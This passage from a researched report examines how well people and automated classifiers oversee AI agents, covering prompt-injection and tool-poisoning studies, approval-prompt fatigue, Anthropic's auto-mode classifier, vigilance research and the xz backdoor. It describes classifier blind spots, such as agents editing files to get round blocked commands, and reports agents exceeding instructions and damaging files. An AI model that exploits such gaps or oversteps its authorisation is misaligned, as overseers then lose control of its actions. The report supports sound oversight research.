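The two studies' results appear to conflict on whether expertise helps. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who rated themselves as beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In HAT-Lab, IT professionals perceived slightly fewer attacks than other participants under all three warnings, and none of them perceived the malicious package under the static notice.

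Li and colleagues call their result the "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output, but assume it worked in a trustworthy way. For example, a programmer might consider whether a recommended package would do the job and never ask where the recommendation came from.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. Professionals and others differed by three to four percentage points, and the paper reports no significance test. If the percentages count tasks, as they seem to, gaps of this size could easily be chance. The result for the malicious package probably means that none of the 22 professionals and three of the 37 others noticed it. If expertise made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that all three people who noticed were in the larger group.

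The group labels also overstate what the study measured. The three groups of "domain professionals" total 119 people, exactly the number who gave IT or technical work as their occupation, so Li and colleagues seem to have compared job categories without testing anyone's skill. They also steered the coding tasks towards people with a relevant background, so the "general users" in those tasks may have included many capable programmers.

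The finding on education is better supported. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.64% of attacks, while those with less education perceived 10.68%, a statistically significant difference. This is still weak evidence that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks. The researchers tested ten characteristics, which makes a chance finding more likely, and they probably counted several tasks by one person as separate results. They also reserved the block containing the medical and coding tasks for people with relevant backgrounds. If more of the highly educated participants were in that block, the difference could come from the tasks.

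Dissanayake's evidence is also limited, because only six participants were beginners and just seven were advanced, participants rated their own skill, and the overall association was barely significant. But the result has a simple explanation, since people who understand Python can more easily see what Python code will do.

Both results could also be true, because the tasks call for different knowledge. A programmer who reads code well may add packages every week and hardly look at their names. Recognising a lookalike depends on the habit of checking who published something, which people can have without knowing how to program. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure skill with a test, then give the same people faulty code, a malicious package and harmless versions of both. Until then, the findings are a reason not to accept a job title as evidence of vigilance, but they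 don't justify preferring an overseer who knows less about the work.

Other traits were also hard to use for choosing an overseer. In HAT-Lab, participants' confidence in their ability to spot AI problems was unrelated to whether they did. Those who had heard of or experienced AI errors, or weren't sure whether they had, did somewhat better than those who hadn't (9.5% compared with 5.0%). Participants who distrusted the agent's answer perceived 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for those who trusted it. But they reported their trust after finishing the task, so noticing the attack may have caused the distrust.

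### Avoiding harm without noticing the trick

A person can stop an attack without recognising it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which this happened. It studied dark patterns, which are web designs that steer people into choices they might not want, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. The 22 participants each did eight tasks themselves and watched a recording of OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, doing eight others. They could pause the recording, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

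Supervision often led to a safer result. People working alone avoided unwanted default settings in 33% of cases, compared with 80% when they supervised the agent. For questions with deliberately confusing wording, the rate rose from 45% to 82%. Tang and colleagues say supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in four of those everyone avoided the trick in both conditions. Results improved in the other ten and got worse in the remaining two tasks.

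However, when asked, 66% of supervisors said they had not been aware of a manipulative design, compared with 59% of those working alone. Supervisors tended to look at the item the agent had chosen and ignore the rest of the page. Many avoided a trick by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Operator also helped people avoid the designs. Tang and colleagues had picked it because it resisted them best in an earlier test, and it sometimes stopped to ask for confirmation.

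The shop's employee could protect customers in the same way, by stopping the agent whenever it opened an unfamiliar page. She would also interrupt a lot of harmless work, which had no consequences in an experiment with recorded tasks but would matter on a busy day. And she might leave a compromised tool installed because she didn't realise it was compromised.

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a related study by an overlapping team, had 39 people fill in web forms under a fictional identity. At one point they saw a privacy policy containing malicious instructions and false reasons for collecting unrelated personal data. All but one participant accepted it. Chen and colleagues conclude that human supervision alone can't guarantee safety, but their participants did the tasks themselves and never supervised an agent. They also had little to lose because their personal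 details were invented.

The result is more relevant to installation. People also have to get past a long tool description or list of permissions before they can do what they want, and they may accept it just as readily. The study's other figures for people are less dependable. For a paid subscription switched on by default, the text gives the share of participants who fell for it as 35.9%, but the table gives 76.9%.

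The four experiments measured different things, so their percentages don't form a ranking:

| Experiment | People and their role | Problem | Harmless tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303, used a compromised agent | Attacks on the agent | None | Perceived a risk in 8.6% to 25.0% of tasks |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36, reviewed an agent's code | Planted faults | Two of six | Resolved 39% of silent defects |
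| Tang and colleagues | 22, worked alone and watched an agent | Manipulative web design | None | Avoidance mostly rose, awareness fell |
| Chen and colleagues | 39, did web tasks themselves | Malicious web pages | None | 38 accepted a malicious policy |

Only HAT-Lab comes close to measuring how often people detect compromised agents, and only one of its nine tasks involved a poisoned tool description. In all four experiments, most or all of the tasks contained a problem, which is very different from using tools that are nearly always safe.

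### Trust and caution afterwards

After HAT-Lab, many participants who hadn't noticed the attack said they trusted AI systems more. Li and colleagues found this most often among those who had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. An alert that fails to reveal an attack might therefore make the next attack more likely to succeed, though the researchers didn't follow anyone into later work to check.

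Li and colleagues also argue that users welcome useful interruptions, because people who saw the alert rated the experience as more pleasant than any other group did. But among those people, participants who perceived nothing despite the alert gave a higher average rating (4.59 out of 5) than those who perceived an attack (3.96).

More than 90% of participants who noticed an attack with the help of a reminder or alert said they would be more careful in future. Li and colleagues take this as support for training people with simulated attacks, but participants were only stating their intentions, within minutes of the experience.

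Dissanayake's experiment provides some evidence about how a visible failure affects behaviour, and the effect seems to have faded quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The second group had six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. Across the whole experiment, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

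Feedback was more clearly associated with improvement. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then resolved 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks fitted the task, and they recognised the faults more often when the evidence was in front of them, though they didn't make extra checks more often. Practice and growing suspicion of the experiment could each explain some of this improvement. One participant said that failing a task made them think "there might be a trap in the questions", and the agent's first attempt was in fact faulty in four of the six tasks.

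## How users answer approval prompts in practice

People in the experiments worked with an agent for only a few tasks, but at work someone may answer dozens of approval prompts a day for months. Anthropic has published figures on how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, answer these prompts. It has also tested whether people or software stop dangerous commands more often.

### What an approval rate can show

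Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and took it as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone doesn't measure how well users detect dangerous commands. If 1% of prompts are for dangerous commands, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of prompts. Suppose two reviewers each see 10,000 prompts, 100 of them for dangerous commands, and each refuses 300. One refuses all 100 dangerous commands and 200 harmless ones, while the other refuses only harmless commands. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but their detection rates are 100% and 0%.

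Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. They are clearly willing to refuse the agent when they have an opinion about the work. But they may reject a plan only because they want the job done differently, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they notice danger.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that remained. Since people mostly write such rules for routine commands, those prompts probably include a higher share of unusual commands, which makes the approval rate slightly more worrying.

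Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect on files clear; some reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not its code. The analysis includes only cases that ended in damage, so it doesn't measure how often prompts prevented it.

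Users also rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

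That may be right, but a user who sees no prompts can object only by interrupting. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic does not list suspected attacks among the common reasons.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence than an approval rate because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

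Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, and the other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
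| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were unlikely to catch its mistakes.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit would produce this decline. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it planted the command at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, perhaps by working faster and reading less.

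The setting may also have affected the result. Testers had little reason to protect an environment that wasn't theirs, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the commands. If they came from the categories the classifier is instructed to block, the classifier had an advantage.

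Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused in the same sessions, or how many the classifier would have blocked. These false-alarm rates are the most important missing figures. Still, the testers would have needed to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, and an unrealistic setting probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Their 13.6% catch rate is also in the same low range as HAT-Lab's results, where an interrupting alert raised the rate to only 25.0%.

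Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings, possibly based on how risky the work was.

### How the classifier decides

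Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with the classifier. Before the classifier runs, the software applies the user's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and calls to outside tools.

According to Anthropic, the review has two stages. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful, or the tools' results, which might contain planted instructions.

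The reasoning stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The complete process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but counted a vague request as permission.

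When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on 128 scenarios with ambiguous permissions. Of the agent's 253 actions, 93 were file changes that auto mode's classifier never reviewed. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited a file to get the same effect. BestHub also reports a high overall miss rate. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from the classifier because users can review them later through version control, but that helps only if someone looks before the change takes effect.

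The classifier could not have detected the copies that postmark-mcp sent, because the server made them internally. It also could not detect a false fare, because it doesn't read tool results. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, lists installing packages already named in a project's files as allowed by default, and one of those packages could be compromised. However, the classifier blocks commands that download and run code, so it might have stopped an agent that followed the poisoned Paperclip guide. The planted-command test covered dangerous commands in general, and Anthropic gives no separate result for compromised tools, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would handle them.

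Another program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the model about them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the combined protection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so it could have lowered the rate only slightly.

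The same test gives better evidence about automated review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. A competitor paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

### Why auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for one business plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep their choice.

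Anthropic's stated reasons for the change were its test results and the amount of work an agent can do without waiting for a person. Writing for the company, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most active developers adopted it first. The company has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to favour the change, because it sells agents and benefits when people leave them running.

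Auto mode was optional at first for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and planned to extend the default within about a month. An unofficial guide, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), found that auto mode was the default on three plans on 26 August and on every plan on 12 November. Sessions configured for American health-privacy law and unattended automated runs still start with manual approval.

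### Experiments with other prompts

Two independent experiments varied how people were asked for permission. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send that. The recipient and file name look right, so the reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from to recognize that the request is unsafe.

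Each group of 20 people saw a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a history in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

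Refusals of unsafe requests rose much more than refusals of harmless ones, so fuller prompts seem to have improved people's judgement as well as making them more cautious. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even if the best prompt were used for every action, and one request in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers with these rates would refuse about 142 harmless requests per 1,000 and usually, but not always, catch the unsafe one.

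*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer prompts would help. In a simulated day, 113 participants who did not work in software supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages.

People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the seven. People who saw fewer prompts were therefore not visibly more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

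A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to be asked each time, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A set of later recruits all joined this group, so its results are less comparable with those of the other groups.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the prompts they saw described consequences in plain language and excessive actions were common. Approval wasn't always a mistake in Yan's study. For example, most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed.

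### Which prompts to keep

The argument for automating routine approvals is that human attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who answers five prompts with one who has answered 300 and is primed to keep approving. The extra prompts can make oversight worse because the dangerous request arrives after the reviewer has stopped reading. Anthropic's results and older research on security warnings support this view.

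But removing prompts can also remove one that would have stopped an attack. In a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), asking only about payment amounts and new payees let attacks succeed in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer required a prompt. The simulation assumed how quickly people tire, so the exact figure means little, but the result shows the risk of keeping the wrong prompts.

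Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, object that commercial agents often force people to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control. Another option is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Sandboxing reduces the number of decisions people have to make without handing those decisions to another model, though someone has to configure the sandbox correctly.

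Anthropic still recommends that users carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. Hossain and colleagues also suggest keeping a person involved, with software blocking clear violations and a person deciding the cases where evidence is missing. When their system automatically blocked both clear violations and cases with missing evidence, completed unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another, though four fewer harmless tasks were completed with each agent. When the software could observe only part of the activity, however, only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed, so a person would have had many more cases to decide.

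Claude Code lets users add rules that require an approval prompt for chosen actions, even in auto mode. If the furniture shop used such an agent, it could allow routine order lookups without a prompt but require approval before the agent emailed a customer list or changed a supplier's bank details. The employee would have few enough prompts to check each one against the original request. If a compromised tool had supplied the bank details, she would also need to confirm them with the supplier before approving.

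## What older inspection work shows about rare threats

Airport screeners and radiologists look for dangers that are almost never present, and psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s. Their results help explain why people stop so few attacks on AI agents, but most participants inspected pictures or dials, while people overseeing agents mainly read text.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that a picture contained none, which suggested they were giving up too early.

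In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed that people often did see the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. They showed 20 young adults 1,400 pictures each and let half of the participants correct their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
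| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The effect of rarity was as large as before without corrections, but no longer statistically significant with them. Each group had only ten people, though, and the corrected miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, so a moderate effect is still possible. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe answered in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009) that corrections don't solve the problem for harder material such as simulated baggage.

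The dispute matters for agents because an overseer often can't take back an approval. Holding an email for 30 seconds before sending it gives the furniture shop's employee a chance to correct a slip, but it won't help if she never noticed the wrong address.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two reasons why people might miss more targets when targets are rare. Their sensitivity might fall, meaning they get worse at telling targets from harmless items, or their criterion might become stricter, meaning they want more evidence before reporting a target. Rarity had a large effect on the criterion and no reliable effect on sensitivity.

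Sensitivity is calculated from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. The reviewer in the earlier examples detects 80% of compromised components and flags 10% of harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.1. If the same reviewer becomes stricter about what to flag, so that only 1% of harmless components are flagged, the formula predicts that the detection rate falls to about 42%. The reviewer is as skilled as before but now misses more than half of the compromised components. In return, at a prevalence of 1%, about 30% of the alarms are real instead of 7%. Becoming stricter is therefore not simply careless, and whether it is a mistake depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a wasted check.

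The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which is a sign of possible publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most experiments also set prevalence between 2% and 5%, and compromised tools may be much rarer.

Feedback is another difference between the laboratory and an overseer's work. The shift was larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, presumably because repeatedly hearing that they had correctly found nothing confirmed that targets were rare. An employee who approves a harmless command seldom gets that feedback, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect on her. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found that misses tripled.

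Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained observers missed rare targets too. Banned objects were scarce in four of the five sets of bags and common in the other. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the set with many threats and kept some of that improvement when threats became scarce again.

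The evidence on radiologists is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study in which rarity had no significant effect on accuracy. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011) reports a later comparison in which radiologists missed 12% of cancers when cancers were common and 30% in normal clinical work.

A particular kind of threat can be rare even when threats as a whole are not. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* uses millions of trials from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so the effects of rarity and unfamiliarity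 are hard to separate. An overseer would face both rare and unfamiliar threats. Someone who has learned to spot the fake prerequisites on ClawHub may still miss a skill like money-radar, which slants its advice to earn its publisher money.

The experiment closest to an overseer's work used email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The effect therefore extends beyond pictures, although each participant at that rate received only three attacks, too few to measure any one person's detection rate well.

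Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because better automatic filters make attacks rarer, which makes people worse at catching the ones that remain. Filters can still reduce the number of successful attacks. Suppose 1,000 emails include 50 attacks and an employee catches 80% of them, so 10 succeed. If a filter removes 45 of the attacks and her detection rate on the other five drops to 50%, only two or three succeed. But it would be a mistake to assume that she still catches 80% of the attacks that get past the filter.

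Most attempts to help people find rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. This would be expected if the bursts made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other items.

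### Watching for a long time

In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a hand move around a clock-like dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps as the first half hour went on. Later researchers found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many monotonous tasks. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, apparently because of this research.

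Studies of working screeners have found a much smaller decline. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. They measured detection with fictional threats, which the airport's software inserted into about 2% of the images each screener saw. Detection fell over time when the workload was high but stayed stable when it was low or average. However, the screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their average session lasted only 35 minutes, so the study may have missed a later decline.

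Other airport data fit this pattern. In a 2016 field study that Buser and colleagues summarise, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of inserted threats at first and 87% after 30 minutes, but those with a slower flow showed no decline. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 test images seen by 1,482 screeners. Detection fell slightly with time, and faster under a heavy workload, but the differences between screeners were larger than either effect.

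Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines. Some think people use up a limited supply of attention, and others think boredom makes their minds wander. Buser and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people save effort by working faster and changing how readily they report a threat. In their study, screeners did spend less time on each bag and send fewer for a manual search as a session went on.

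This explanation would also fit Anthropic's planted-command test, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. It suggests that the pace of requests may matter more than the length of a shift. An employee supervising five agents at once may face the heavy workload that hurt the screeners' performance, even in her first ten minutes.

Mackworth's clock experiment is a poor model for approval prompts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a screening image stays visible until the inspector moves on. An approval prompt also stays on screen until the overseer answers it. Watching an agent live is closer to the clock experiment, because a suspicious tool call can scroll out of sight while the overseer is looking elsewhere.

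### Relying on automation that usually works

People also watch a system less closely when it has worked well, a tendency called automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. Participants caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job.

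An overseer is in the more difficult position, because people delegate work to an agent so they can do something else. Telling the shop's employee to watch the agent more closely would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. Setting aside ten minutes to review the day's unusual calls, with no other work open, would be closer to the conditions under which people did well.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. If a system fails once in 10,000 operations, a sensible person checks it rarely and will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to establish how often the person should have checked, then show that the person checked less often. Nobody has worked out how often people should check AI agents, so a low detection rate alone is weak grounds for blaming the overseer.

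The gauges also showed every failure to anyone who looked, whereas an agent's screen may show nothing wrong, as with postmark-mcp.

### Warnings people have seen before

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), using brain scans and eye tracking over a working week. Attention to warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less often over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

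Changing how a warning looks may get people to look at it without showing them what is wrong. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested designs meant to draw attention to the part of a dialog that mattered. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw the same dialog with nothing useful in one field, and then critical information appeared in that field. Some designs only highlighted the field, while others also delayed the dangerous option or made people interact with the field before continuing. People who saw the second kind were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog.

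This result applies to approval prompts better than most older research does, since both involve short texts with a button. Before the agent sends an email, for example, the prompt could require the employee to select the recipient's address. This design works only if the dialog contains the clue, and employees would probably start selecting out of habit if every file read required it.

### Finding planted faults in code

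An overseer who can read a component's code has better evidence than any prompt provides, but experiments with developers show that readers can still miss a lot. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security weaknesses in a small web application. No developer found all the known weaknesses, and about a fifth found none. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real weaknesses also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may have differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

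These developers knew they were looking for security problems, whereas developers in ordinary reviews mostly check whether the code works. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 participants and found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code and its faults.

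However, an instruction can't supply missing knowledge. In an earlier experiment by Braz and colleagues, 60 of 146 participants failed to find a common type of vulnerability even after a warning that it was there.

A simple request had a large effect on Braz's reviewers, but in HAT-Lab a persistent reminder raised the share of tasks in which people perceived an attack to only 20%. This may be because the reviewers had the faulty code in front of them, while many HAT-Lab participants had only the agent's false account. A request to "check for security" is therefore most useful to someone who has the component's files open and can read them.

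The vulnerabilities planted in these experiments mostly imitate honest mistakes. A malicious author can disguise harmful code, split it between files or add it after the review, so reviewers would probably detect compromised tools less often than these experiments suggest. Poisoned tool descriptions are a partial exception, since reviewers can understand many of them without knowing how to program.

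### The xz backdoor

The best-known case of a person noticing a supply-chain attack began with a half-second delay in remote logins. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring the performance of a Linux system and needed it to be otherwise idle. He noticed that remote login attempts were using a surprising amount of processing power, even though they failed immediately. Each attempt took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3.

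Freund traced the extra time to a compression library called xz. He then remembered seeing odd error messages involving the same library in automated tests a few weeks earlier. By following both clues, he found a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of affected computers. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first compromised release and before most stable versions of Linux had adopted it.

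The backdoor came from a trusted maintainer using the name Jia Tan, who had contributed useful work for more than two years and gradually gained the authority to publish releases. Part of the malicious code was disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it. Checking the publisher would not have helped either, because the publisher was genuine.

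Freund's discovery depended on the backdoor being slow enough to notice, which an organisation can't control. It also depended on him measuring performance at the time and having the skill to trace the cause and the curiosity to keep going.

Unexplained delays are an even weaker clue with AI agents. A language model may take three seconds to answer one request and twenty to answer the next, so an extra half second would be hard to notice. The shop could make a change easier to see by recording the email server's own response times, but most changes would have innocent causes, such as a busy network or an ordinary update.

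## The skills an overseer needs, and how they are trained and tested

An organisation can't ensure that its agents' overseers will be as lucky as Andres Freund was, but it can decide which skills they need, teach those skills, and test for them.

### Eight acts an examiner can watch for

It is more useful to work out what a competent overseer would do at each checkpoint, from installation to later audit, than to tell people to "stay vigilant". That is a poor instruction, partly because nobody can check whether a person has followed it.

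| Skill | What the person does | Who can be expected to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a publisher | Starts from the maker's own website and finds the component there | Everyone who installs tools |
| Read descriptions and changes | Opens the full text, points out instructions about other tools or private data, explains each difference from the last version | Developers; other users if the text is short and plain |
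| Judge whether a call fits the task | Names any recipient, file or data that the request didn't need | Everyone |
| Seek evidence that could expose a fault | Checks the result against a source the suspect tool doesn't control | Everyone |
| Recognise unexpected access | Finds a network connection or opened file that the task doesn't explain | Security analysts, some developers |
| Stop the agent | Ends the run and disconnects the tool | Everyone |
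| Revoke credentials | Cancels the key at the service that issued it and confirms that it no longer works | Administrators and analysts |
| Report | Gives the component's name and version, the time and what looked wrong, and keeps the records | Everyone |

Some of these acts protect people only if they are done in the right way. A person who verifies a publisher by following the link in the listing may land on the attacker's website, as users of AIR's test skill would have. Someone checking a call should decide what the task needs before looking at what the agent did. If the analyst in Microsoft's invoice example had first noted "one supplier, one invoice", the thirty unpaid invoices would have been harder to overlook.

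Stopping the agent doesn't revoke its credentials. When the furniture shop's employee presses stop, the model stops choosing actions, but the email server may still be running on the shop's computer with a key to the mail account. Someone has to disconnect the server and cancel the key at the email service. They should do this from a different computer, because malware that steals passwords on the first one could also steal the replacement key.

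An overseer who isn't a specialist should disconnect a malicious tool, leave its files alone and report it. Deleting the tool immediately, which may be the overseer's first impulse, can destroy evidence that others need. The poisoned Paperclip guide installed a program that stole credentials and then erased itself, which made the remaining files and logs more valuable.

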